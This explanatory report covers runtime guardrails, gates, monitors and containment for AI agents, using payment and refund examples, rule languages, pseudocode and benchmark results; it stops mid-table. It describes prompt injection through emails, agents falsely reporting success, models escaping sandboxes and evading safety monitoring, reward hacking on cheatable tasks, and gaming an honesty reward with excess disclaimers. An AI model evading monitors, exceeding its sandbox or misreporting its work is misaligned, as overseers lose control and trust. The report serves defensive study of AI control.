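# Runtime monitoring and guardrails for controlling AI agent outputs

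## How an AI agent acts and where a safeguard can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. A chatbot only returns text to a person, but an agent can also send emails, move money or edit files, and it can take many such actions in a row before a person looks at any of them. Runtime safeguards are software outside the model that watches, blocks, rewrites or confines what the agent does while it runs, without changing the model itself.

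A useful example comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mostly theoretical study of which rules such safeguards can enforce. An assistant handles email and payments for one user. It has a tool called `send_email`, which takes a recipient and a body, and a tool called `transfer`, which takes a recipient and an amount. Three rules apply to it:

1. It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
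2. Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed total per day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

### Once round the agent loop

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Dana 80 euros and let her know. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, puts this request into a prompt along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then generates a reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the reply is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests a call to `transfer` with Dana and 80 as arguments. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The second reply might be a `send_email` call and the third a closing message, which ends the turn. Longer tasks follow the same pattern,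 and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, and other code does the work. Most of what a safeguard can do depends on this gap, because the request is only text until it is carried out, and software can still decline it. At that stage it is a proposed action; whatever finally takes effect is the committed action. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking agents in customer-service settings, divides the work the same way, with the model proposing a change and a separate program deciding whether the rules allow it.

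Application developers cannot always place a check between a model's request to use a tool and the tool's execution. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. These operations have usually finished by the time the application receives the response, so the application can read what happened but cannot block it.

### Three meanings of "output"

People use "output" to mean the text the model writes, the action that takes effect, or the state of the world afterwards. For the assistant, these are the message "I've paid Dana", the transfer the harness ran, and the money in Dana's account.

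An agent's text can be wrong about the state of the system it acts on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, has a category for the same fault in email, where the tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the message was sent.

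A common way for an AI agent to fail is to report success without having completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and measures it on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal-app tasks whose outcomes are checked against a database. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false success made up 75.8% of failures. This figure does not measure how often agents fail.

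An action can also take effect exactly as proposed and still leave the wrong state. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had completed all of those steps, but it had created the branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy.

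It matters whether a safeguard acts on the agent's text, its actions or the state of the world. A filter on the closing message controls text, while a check on tool calls controls actions. The check can influence the state only through those actions, and the state also depends on the bank, the mail server and other people.

### Four points where a check can stand

| Point in the loop | What the check reads | What it can still prevent |
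|---|---|---|
| On input | The user's request | The start of the run |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The action |
| On a tool's result | What the tool returned, such as the text of an incoming email | The model's use of that text in later steps |
| On the final answer | The closing message | The user's seeing that message |

The Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks that Microsoft published in June 2026, uses a finer division of eight points. It includes these four and adds one before and one after every call to the model, one at startup and one at shutdown.

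For an irreversible action, the important place for a check is before the tool call, because that is the last point at which software can refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, before or after a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs afterwards can replace the result before the model receives it, but it cannot undo the call. Checking results is still useful because they can contain prompt injection, which is text an attacker wrote to steer the assistant. For instance, an incoming email may include an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, and a check that removes this text may prevent the assistant from following it.

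OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes running an input check either before the main model or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel saves time, but the agent may already be working when the check finds a problem. OpenAI also warns that when several agents pass work along a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. It therefore recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which for the assistant means directly in front of `send_email` and `transfer`. Even there, a check covers only the actions that pass through it, a limit that *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) set out to measure.

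### Verdicts

A gate is a check that decides on a proposed action before it takes effect. It can allow the call, so the harness runs it as proposed, or block it, so it has no outside effect. It can also replace the call with another, such as the same email with an account number removed, or ask a human to decide. When OpenAI's toolkit asks a human, it pauses the run and records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The application stores the state of the run, so a person can approve or reject the call later without starting again. Products name and divide these decisions differently (Microsoft's standard adds a warning, for example), but these four cover most of what gates do.

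A block usually does not end the run. The harness returns the refusal to the model in place of a result, and the model proposes something else. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attach a reason to each rejection so that the agent can re-plan. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) send corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, and allow a set number of retries. If the agent uses them all, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

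Feedback of this kind helps when a call was merely malformed, but it also changes what the agent proposes next, sometimes for the worse. Ray ran 389 matched pairs of agent runs, with and without a gate, on tasks containing injected text meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs and only with it in 5.

A safeguard's verdict has no effect unless other code acts on it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 open-source agent systems, describes a failure of this kind in Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers. In the study's tests, Skyvern's policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

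### Failing open and failing closed

Gates are software, so they can crash, time out or receive replies they cannot parse. When this happens, a gate fails open if the action still goes ahead and fails closed if the action stops.

Both choices have drawbacks. Claude Code's hooks fail open by default on most events, so a mistyped file path can stop a check from running and let every call through. The setting `onFailure: "block"` reverses this. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open by design, so that a bug in a gate does not stop legitimate work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safeguard for robots controlled by a language model, fails closed and rejects an action if its authorisation has expired or the policy checker hits an error. Because the robot may then stop working whenever the gate, the clock or the network is down, the design allows a small set of emergency actions authorised in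 advance, such as stopping all motion or requesting human help.

The right choice can differ between tools in the same agent. For the payments assistant, a transfer should probably fail closed, since a late payment is usually easier to correct than a wrong one. A tool that only looks up exchange rates could fail open with little risk.

Sometimes a gate fails open even though no one clearly decided that it should. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues traced six paths by which this check can return a verdict, and five of them allow the call. An empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request all count as approval. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the first check has already converted the error into an ordinary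 approval.

### Guardrails, monitors and containment

A guardrail is any check outside the model that can change what the agent takes in, does or shows while it runs. Gates are one kind of guardrail. A monitor observes a run and raises alerts, and it may also be able to stop an action. If it can only raise alerts, a person may not learn of a bad transfer until the next morning. But a monitor can follow the whole trajectory (the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results), while many gates check one call at a time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers record and check agent behaviour, adds verification after the run, which helps with audit and recovery.

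Containment limits what the agent's software can reach, through sandboxes, restricted permissions or a blocked network. *AgentTrust* (2026) proposes a system for judging tool calls and treats it as complementary to containment. The system can be layered on top of isolation, which constrains where actions execute.

The daily cap shows how guardrails, monitors and containment differ. A guardrail adds up the day's transfers and refuses any that would take the total above 500 euros. A monitor flags an unusual run of payments. Containment gives the assistant a separate account with 500 euros in it and no overdraft, so it cannot spend more than that, whatever method it uses.

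An instruction in the prompt is none of these. Weng and colleagues grade constraints by how firmly the program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, and nothing checks whether the model complies. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound constraint cannot fail because the program lacks the means to break it. Of the constraints that the 40 systems placed in their requests to models, 67% were prompt-only. At least 268 of these concerned form, such as the maximum length of a list, and code could have checked them.

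### What code can check and what needs a judge

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are plain code. They read the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and the same input always produces the same verdict. Gates like these would work for two of the assistant's three rules.

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if the new total would stay within the limit. If Dana has already received 450 euros today and the cap is 500, the gate blocks a transfer of 80. The total should include only committed transfers, because otherwise blocked attempts would use up the allowance. The date must come from a trusted clock, never from text the model wrote.

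A single stored flag is enough for revocation, and code can set it when the user presses a button. If the user instead writes "please leave my accounts alone from now on", something must first recognise that sentence as a revocation, which plain code does poorly.

The rule on personal data has two parts. The gate can look up whether the recipient is on the approved list and, if so, allow the email without reading it. Otherwise, the body has to be checked for personal data, which depends on its meaning. Code can find a phone number by its pattern, but it will not reliably recognize "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" as a medical fact about an identifiable person. Ray assigns this second part to a judge, a trained classifier or language model that scores text and can be wrong.

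### Miss rate and false-block rate

A judge's miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 emails to recipients not on the approved list, 20 of which contain personal data.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 18 | 2 | 20 |
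| No personal data | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 2/20, or 10%, and the false-block rate is 49/980, or 5%. Because violations are rare, nearly three in four blocks are mistakes (49 of 67), even though both rates look tolerable. Rarity also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. This judge is right on 949 of 1,000 emails, while one that allowed everything would be right on 980 and miss every violation.

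A judge normally produces a score, and the gate blocks when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray ran a small agent 949 times each with no gate, a strict gate and a more lenient gate. Without a gate, injected attacks succeeded in 4.7% of runs and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. The strict gate cut successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and task completion fell to 18.0%. The more lenient gate intervened in 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no gate.

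## Restricting an agent from outside and changing what the model produces

A gate controls which of a model's proposed actions take effect, but it does not make the model more likely to propose the right ones. These effects are easy to confuse because the record of executed actions can be the same whether a gate blocked the model's bad proposals or the model made none.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, and the software running the model draws one of them. For example, imagine a customer-service agent with a refund tool, whose only rule is that no refund may exceed 200 euros. When a customer asks for money back, the model's next call might be the correct refund with probability 0.60, a refund under the cap to the wrong customer with probability 0.30, and a refund over the cap with probability 0.10. A gate that enforces the rule checks only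 the amount, so it blocks only the over-cap refund.

### Blocking and redrawing

The missing 0.10 depends on how the harness responds to a blocked call. If it stops after blocking the call, no refund goes out in those cases. It could instead discard the call and sample again from the same prompt until a call passes.

| Outcome | Model proposes | Block and stop | Redraw until a call passes |
|---|---|---|---|
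| Correct refund | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| Wrong customer, under the cap | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Over the cap | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the redrawing column, each permitted action a has probability p(a)/Z, where p(a) is the probability that the model proposes a and Z is the total probability of all permitted actions, here 0.90. The model can propose a on the first draw, with probability p(a); on the second draw after one forbidden proposal, with probability (1 − Z) × p(a); on the third after two, with probability (1 − Z)² × p(a); and so on. These terms add up to p(a)/Z.

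Since Z is the same for every permitted action, it cancels when we compare two of them, so the odds of a against b are p(a)/p(b) both before and after the gate. In the example, the correct refund remains twice as likely as the wrong-customer refund. Limiting the number of redraws does not change this, because the limit scales both probabilities by the same factor and leaves a small probability of doing nothing.

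Redrawing therefore made the permitted error more frequent, raising it from 0.30 to 0.333. The increase is small here only because the model rarely breaks the cap. If it proposed an over-cap refund with probability 0.80 and each of the other two with probability 0.10, redrawing would raise each of those two to 0.50. The wrong customer would then receive money five times as often as if the system had blocked the over-cap refund and stopped. Stopping is the safer response when the model often breaks a rule that covers only part of what the operator cares about.

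Redrawing, usually called rejection sampling, can also be slow. It takes 1/Z draws on average, so if a model proposes something permitted one time in a hundred, each action takes an average of a hundred draws. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this inefficiency as the reason researchers developed other methods.

### Gates that shift the odds

The cancellation depends on the gate treating all permitted actions alike. Suppose the operator adds a judge that compares the recipient with the conversation and stops 80% of wrong-customer refunds and 5% of correct ones. The probability of a committed correct refund on the first draw is then 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the probability of a committed wrong-customer refund is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The odds of a correct refund against a wrong-customer one rise from 2:1 to 9.5:1. The model still proposes wrong-customer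 refunds as often as before, so the whole improvement comes from the judge's ability to tell the two kinds of refund apart. A judge that stopped the same share of both would leave the odds at 2:1, however strict it was.

Replacement also changes the probabilities, since whoever writes the gate chooses where the blocked probability goes. If the gate turns every over-cap refund into a request for human approval, that request gets the 0.10. If it reduces the amount to 200 euros and keeps the recipient, the outcome depends on the recipient. Ray requires the replacement itself to be permitted given everything the agent has already done. Under that condition, replacement can save useful work that a plain block would lose, but Ray proves that it does not enlarge the set of rules a gate can enforce.

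### Instructions and training

Other methods act on the model's probabilities directly. The easiest is to write the rule into the prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account, and had been told to complain if refused. The model tried to send the money to PayPal. The instruction may well have made that tool call less likely, but it did not rule it out.

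Training can change much more. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules about the order, number and arguments of an agent's tool calls, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this score as half of its reward and the rest based on correct answers and similarity to a reference run. On 360 test tasks, the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The trained model also needed only about 9 tool calls per task instead of 50. On 39 tasks whose patterns were absent from training, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

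A gate that enforced the same rules could not have taught the model to solve those tasks. But with a score of 0.78, the model still broke many rules, and it still solved none of the tasks in one family, which had nested loops and branches. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model and used artificial arithmetic functions as tools, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real work. The general tradeoff still seems likely to apply there. Training can improve the choice among permitted actions, which a cap check cannot do, but it does not reduce the probability of a forbidden action to zero.

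### Generating only permitted actions

Software can restrict a model while it is still writing. A model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software can set a token's probability to zero if no permitted reply could begin with the text so far followed by that token. This is called masking, or grammar-constrained decoding when a formal grammar defines the permitted replies. It requires control over the model's token probabilities, which most companies do not give to outside customers.

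Masking can give different results from redrawing, although it looks like a more efficient way to do the same thing. Suppose the model writes the customer's name before the amount, and the over-cap refund was also going to the wrong customer. The wrong name then has a total probability of 0.40. The mask allows that name because a permitted refund to that customer exists. Once the model has written the name, the mask rules out the large amount, so the model can only finish with a smaller refund to the wrong customer. Masking therefore gives 0.60 correct and 0.40 wrong, which is worse than the 0.667 and 0.333 from redrawing. If the over-cap refund had been going to the right customer, masking would have given 0.70 and 0.30.

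*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case. A grammar permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000, and all 16 strings that start with 1. If a model that picks each digit at random is restricted to these strings, it should produce each with probability 1/17. Under masking, it starts with 0 half the time and then has only one way to continue, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2. The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to produce a permitted output. In the refund example, that chance is 1 for the right name and 0.75 for the wrong one, which restores the odds of 2 to 1. Computing this chance exactly is impractical, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it. Their fuller versions cut the average distortion to roughly a quarter or a fifth of masking's, by a standard measure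 of distance between distributions, and take at most 1.25 times as long.

Even a perfect correction would only recover the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Decode-Time Grammars* that their guarantees concern what the software can emit, "not what the model prefers". Their system builds the mask from the current environment, so a model writing a database query can name only columns that exist. On a set of such queries, the system raised the share that returned the right result from 76% to 100%. This works very well when the main mistake is naming a nonexistent column. A similar mask on the refund tool could guarantee that the customer number belongs to a real customer, but not that it belongs to the customer who made the request.

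Training and masking can also work together. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during training, scores the complete outputs, and updates the model from those scores. The mask still blocks forbidden outputs, and training adjusts the probabilities of the rest.

### Agent-C, a case in between

Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, blocks tool calls as a gate does, but it also changes what the model writes next, without changing the model's internal parameters. Its rules can refer to the history of a run and to the database, for example that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run and uses a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) to check whether the rules can still be satisfied. If they can't, Agent-C blocks the call, goes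 back to the point where the model chose the tool, and has it generate another call, with a penalty against repeating the violation.

This rewinding works only on models whose token probabilities are accessible. For Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again, which is much closer to an ordinary gate with redraws. The Claude tests ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely reply, so redrawing would not have been enough without a change to the prompt. When Agent-C runs out of attempts, it issues a harmless error call whose message is included in what the model reads next.

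The ICLR 2026 version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports these results on simulated shop and airline customer service:

| Model | Runs that kept to the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 66.1% → 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 61.0% → 64.3% |

The 100% figure follows from the design, since Agent-C releases only calls that the solver accepts. The guarantee applies to the rules as written. Task completion also rose by about three points, which was less predictable because strict enforcement might have lowered it.

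However, Agent-C improves compliance much more than task completion. On the ordinary airline tasks in the 2025 version, Claude alone followed the rules in 70% of runs and completed the task within the rules in 42%. With Agent-C, those figures rose to 100% and 43.5%. The share of runs that broke no rule but failed the task therefore doubled, from 28% to about 56%. Most of the runs that Agent-C brought into compliance still failed, but this may be worthwhile when the alternative is a leaked address or a stolen refund.

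How the software obtains the replacement call also matters. Kamath and colleagues compared rewinding with prompting again, using the open model Qwen3-8B under the same rules. The model completed 42.1% of shop tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with prompting again, with perfect compliance in both cases. Prompting again discarded about 257 tokens per use of the model, compared with 18 for rewinding.

### What the agent does after a block

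The calculation for redrawing assumed that the prompt stays the same after a block. Most harnesses add the refusal to the prompt, so the next proposal comes from a different distribution. In the refund example, the blocked action's 0.10 goes to whatever the model proposes after the refusal. If that is always the correct refund, the totals are 0.70 for the correct refund and 0.30 for the wrong customer, and if it is always the wrong customer, they are 0.60 and 0.40. Over a long run the effect can be larger, because the refusal stays in the prompt and may influence every later step.

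Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, compared ending the run after a suspicious call with returning the reason to the agent. They used the same trained judge in both cases, on tasks that included prompt injection. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of such tasks, the results were:

| Response to a flagged call | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
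| No safeguard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 0.95% | 20.8% |
| Return the reason and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Returning the reason kept almost all of the protection and doubled the number of completed tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended runs also had a separate filter on its inputs. A test on another benchmark, with a smaller agent, isolates the effect of the feedback better. Without a safeguard, attacks succeeded in 86.5% of runs. With the same judge and the same training, they succeeded in 26% when the agent received only the judge's safety rating, and in 7% when it also received the judge's analysis of the request and the suspected attack.

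Guardrails now commonly block an unsafe action and give the agent feedback so that it can try again. *StepGuard* (2026) replaces an unsafe call with a message that prompts the agent to reflect. *OSGuard* (2026) does much the same for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the agent then proposes a new action from the same state. In *GuardianAgentBench*, if the last retry fails, a person takes over and receives the full history of the run and all the feedback.

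Feedback does not always help. Elkoussy and Perez also used their rules as a gate on seven models that had no extra training. One version blocked a violating call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the agent insisted on it. Compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and fell slightly for the other two, which had scored well without the gate. Another version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For three of the seven models, this gave lower compliance than no gate, because a run that ends early cannot complete the steps the rules require. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps or hurts.

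### Closed-loop tests

An experiment is closed-loop when the gate acts during the run and the agent goes on to respond to what the gate did. Ray's comparison of a strict and a lenient gate was of this kind. The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters, working through AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The totals hide large differences between the groups:

| Task group (runs per condition) | Attack success, no gate → strict gate | Calls the strict gate blocked | Tasks completed, no gate → strict gate |
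|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (144) | 8.3% → 0% | 91% | 38.2% → 37.5% |
| Slack messaging (105) | 23.8% → 2.9% | 60% | 21.9% → 16.2% |
| Travel (140) | 5.7% → 0.7% | 62% | 10.7% → 6.4% |
| Office workspace (560) | 0% → 0% | 85% | 26.4% → 16.3% |
| All (949) | 4.7% → 0.4% | 78% | 25.4% → 18.0% |

In the workspace group, no attack succeeded with or without a gate, so the strict gate had nothing to prevent. Yet about four-fifths of the tasks lost to that gate were in this group. In banking, the strict gate blocked nine in ten calls, but the agent completed almost as many tasks as before. The number of blocked calls would not have predicted either result. The lenient gate, which used a larger judge and a higher threshold, clearly changed the attack success rate only in the Slack group, cutting it from 23.8% to 10.5%.

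Ray obtained the matched pairs by repeating the three groups in which attacks had succeeded. If a gate did nothing but remove actions, no attack should succeed only when the gate is present. Yet this happened in 5 cases with the strict gate and 22 with the lenient one, while in 29 cases the attack succeeded only without the lenient gate. Ray attributes the successes that occurred only with a gate to the agent taking a different course after a call was blocked, which sometimes led to a different attack.

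That is plausible, but some of the 22 cases may be noise. On the same 389 combinations of task and attack, 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first experiment and 38 in the repeat, even though Ray had set both agent and judge to minimise randomness. Running the ungated agent twice and comparing the results for each combination would show how many reversals happen without a gate. The strict gate's net benefit is too large to be explained by noise.

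### Why logs of unguarded runs are not enough

A developer can test a new gate on old logs by applying it to every call in, say, a thousand recorded runs and counting the violations it would have caught. This takes little effort and risks nothing, but each run is informative only up to the first call the gate would have blocked, because the rest of the run would not have happened as recorded.

Ray proves the point with two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No analysis of the ungated logs can tell the agents apart, however many logs there are, because those logs contain no blocks. If the gate refuses a 300-euro refund, for example, the harmless version of the refund agent might ask a supervisor, while the other might send two refunds of 150 euros.

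How an agent responds to being blocked can also affect which gate is best. Ray uses a small model in which a blocked agent gets one more try. The judge always gives the second proposal the same safety score, but the chance that it is a violation is 60% if the first attempt looked dangerous and 2% if it did not. The gate must keep the risk of an unsafe run to at most 5%. A gate that takes the first attempt into account can do this while blocking an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run. One that uses only the current score and the step number must block 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold must block 1.14. The numbers are invented, but the advantage of using the first attempt comes from the agent's reaction to being blocked, which can be measured only in runs with a gate in place.

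### Symptoms and causes

A gate that leaves the model's tendencies unchanged may be treating only a symptom. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the Substack site thezvi, made this objection in July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that an internal model, built to work for long periods, had got around its sandbox. The company had paused use of the model, then resumed it with better monitoring and some further training. Mowshowitz praised the disclosure and the pause, but objected that the new safeguards worked mostly by catching attempts and helping the model retain its instructions, "not by removing the motivation to try".

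If a judge misses a fixed share of violations, the number that get through depends on how many the agent attempts. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests and attempts a violation in 10% of them, and a judge misses 2% of violations. Of the 1,000 attempts, 20 get through. With ten times as many requests, 200 would get through. If training cut the attempts to 1% of the original 10,000 requests, the same judge would miss 2.

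Mowshowitz mainly worries that the miss rate will not stay at 2%. A more capable model will find gaps that nobody anticipated, and one that can keep trying and see what gets flagged will eventually learn how to avoid it. He also thinks that developers who respond to each attempt by patching one gap ignore a warning, and may never deal with the reason for the attempts. He still calls outside control a fine part of defence in depth as long as the model is plausibly aligned, meaning plausibly trying to do what its users want.

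Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in August, after Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. In it, Anthropic describes rebuilt containment and monitoring but concedes that such measures "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". One suspected cause is training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is fairly good evidence that causes of this kind exist and that developers can act on them, whereas restricting the finished model from outside would have left them in place.

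The reply to Mowshowitz is that work on causes fails too, as Anthropic's account shows. In spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, and other flawed tasks went undetected. In February, Anthropic had undone three days of training on one model, partly because the model was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A developer who relied on training alone would have had nothing to stop the actions resulting from these mistakes.

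I find the case for using both convincing, but it does not fully answer Mowshowitz.

A record of blocked attempts is evidence about the model, and a developer who counts every block as a success will ignore that evidence. Training and monitoring can also interfere with each other. If training rewards finished tasks while a classifier stops the violations it recognises, only the violations it misses can still earn a reward, and training may make those more common. When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

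## Checking each tool call against written rules

A deterministic gate is plain code that compares each proposed tool call with written rules, so a customer can't override a rule by arguing. But it enforces only the rules its author wrote, and it relies on whatever facts it can look up.

### One payment through a gate

In the earlier example, the assistant tries to send 80 euros to Dana, who has already received 450 of the 500 euros allowed per day. The harness holds the call and passes the tool's name and arguments to the gate. The gate finds Dana's account number and looks up how much the assistant has sent to that account today. It then returns a block, with the reason that only 50 euros remain for this recipient, so the assistant can ask the user what to do.

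In pseudocode, with amounts in cents:

```
before transfer(recipient, amount):
    if amount is not a whole number above 0:
        return BLOCK, "invalid amount"
    key = (account_number(recipient), trusted_clock.today())
    if spent[key] + amount > 50000:
        return BLOCK, "cents left today: " + (50000 - spent[key])
    spent[key] = spent[key] + amount
    return ALLOW
```

The total `spent[key]` starts at 0 for each new pair of account and date, so it needs no reset at midnight. Without the first check, a negative amount would lower the total and allow a larger payment later. The key contains the account number because the model might write "Dana" in one call and her full name in the next.

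The gate adds each transfer to the recipient's total before the bank moves any money. Suppose Dana has received 400 euros and the agent proposes two transfers of 80 at the same moment. If the gate counted only completed transfers, it would check each one against a total of 400 and allow both, taking Dana to 560, which is over the cap. LeanGuard, the checker that *LEANGUARD* describes, avoids this by reserving the amount before the tool runs. If the bank reports that a transfer failed, the software can release the reservation. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the money moved, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and does not retry the call automatically. Dana may then receive less than the cap allows, but the total cannot exceed it.

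### Writing rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. One of their examples concerns transfers to people outside the user's family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it pauses the run and asks the user. A rule with several conditions takes effect only if all of them hold. A rule can also stop the run, carry out an action chosen in advance, or prompt the model to re-examine its plan, in which case the outcome still depends on the model.

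The rule is short because most of the logic is in `is_to_family_member`, a function that a developer has to supply. A rule for a daily cap would look much the same, with a condition such as `over_daily_cap` that does the arithmetic above. Keeping the logic in functions makes the rules easy to read, but a reviewer who reads only the rules will miss any mistakes in the functions.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including a robot agent and a self-driving system, and found that its checks took milliseconds. With the rules in place, the robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, where it had previously carried out up to 79% of those in a category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

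For an agent that writes and runs code, they report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe runs. The agent received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding 58 cases from two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault in question. Most of the remaining misses (22 of 31) were side-channel vulnerabilities, where code leaks a secret indirectly, such as through how long it takes to run. The researchers also reviewed the 333 flagged programs by hand and let 58 run because they could do no harm.

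These are good results, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contain. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules and tested those on new cases. The o1 rules flagged 87% of the risky code and kept the self-driving system within the law in five of the eight scenarios. For the robot, they caught 71% of the hazards, and about 96% of what they flagged was hazardous. A rule drafted by a model is still deterministic in use, so a developer can read and correct it beforehand.

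### A common format for rules

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. To use it with another framework, a developer has to find the equivalent places to attach it. Microsoft describes the same problem among its customers, whose security teams had no single place to write or audit rules for agents built in different ways.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is an attempt at a common format. A developer writes a manifest file that lists the points in the agent loop where a check should run and the policy that applies at each. The policy can be written in Rego, an existing language for access rules. At each point, the host (the software that runs the agent) supplies a snapshot of the situation. The specification arranges this into a standard input containing the item being checked, such as a tool's arguments, the snapshot, the tool's security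 labels and any findings from classifiers or other services. The verdict is allow, warn, deny or escalate.

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A Python program and a JavaScript program load the same manifest, and both block the same email. A company can therefore move its agent from one language to the other without rewriting the rule.

However, each check is independent and keeps no running total, so the host must include the day's transfers in the snapshot to enforce the daily cap. Two hosts with the same manifest could therefore get different results for the same payment if only one counts pending transfers. The format is also new, and the manifest in Microsoft's announcement uses version 0.3.1-beta, although the makers of CrewAI, another agent framework, already support the effort.

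### Tools that accept forbidden changes

A gate is most useful when the tool behind it would carry out a forbidden call without raising an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* studies this situation on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent is supposed to follow a written airline policy, but the tools do not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that type of ticket. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

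The researchers added four gates. These checked that a reservation was eligible for cancellation, that baggage changes followed the allowance, that the number of passengers stayed the same, and that the agent had read a record before changing it. They then compared the share of successful runs with and without the gates:

| Agent and tasks | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
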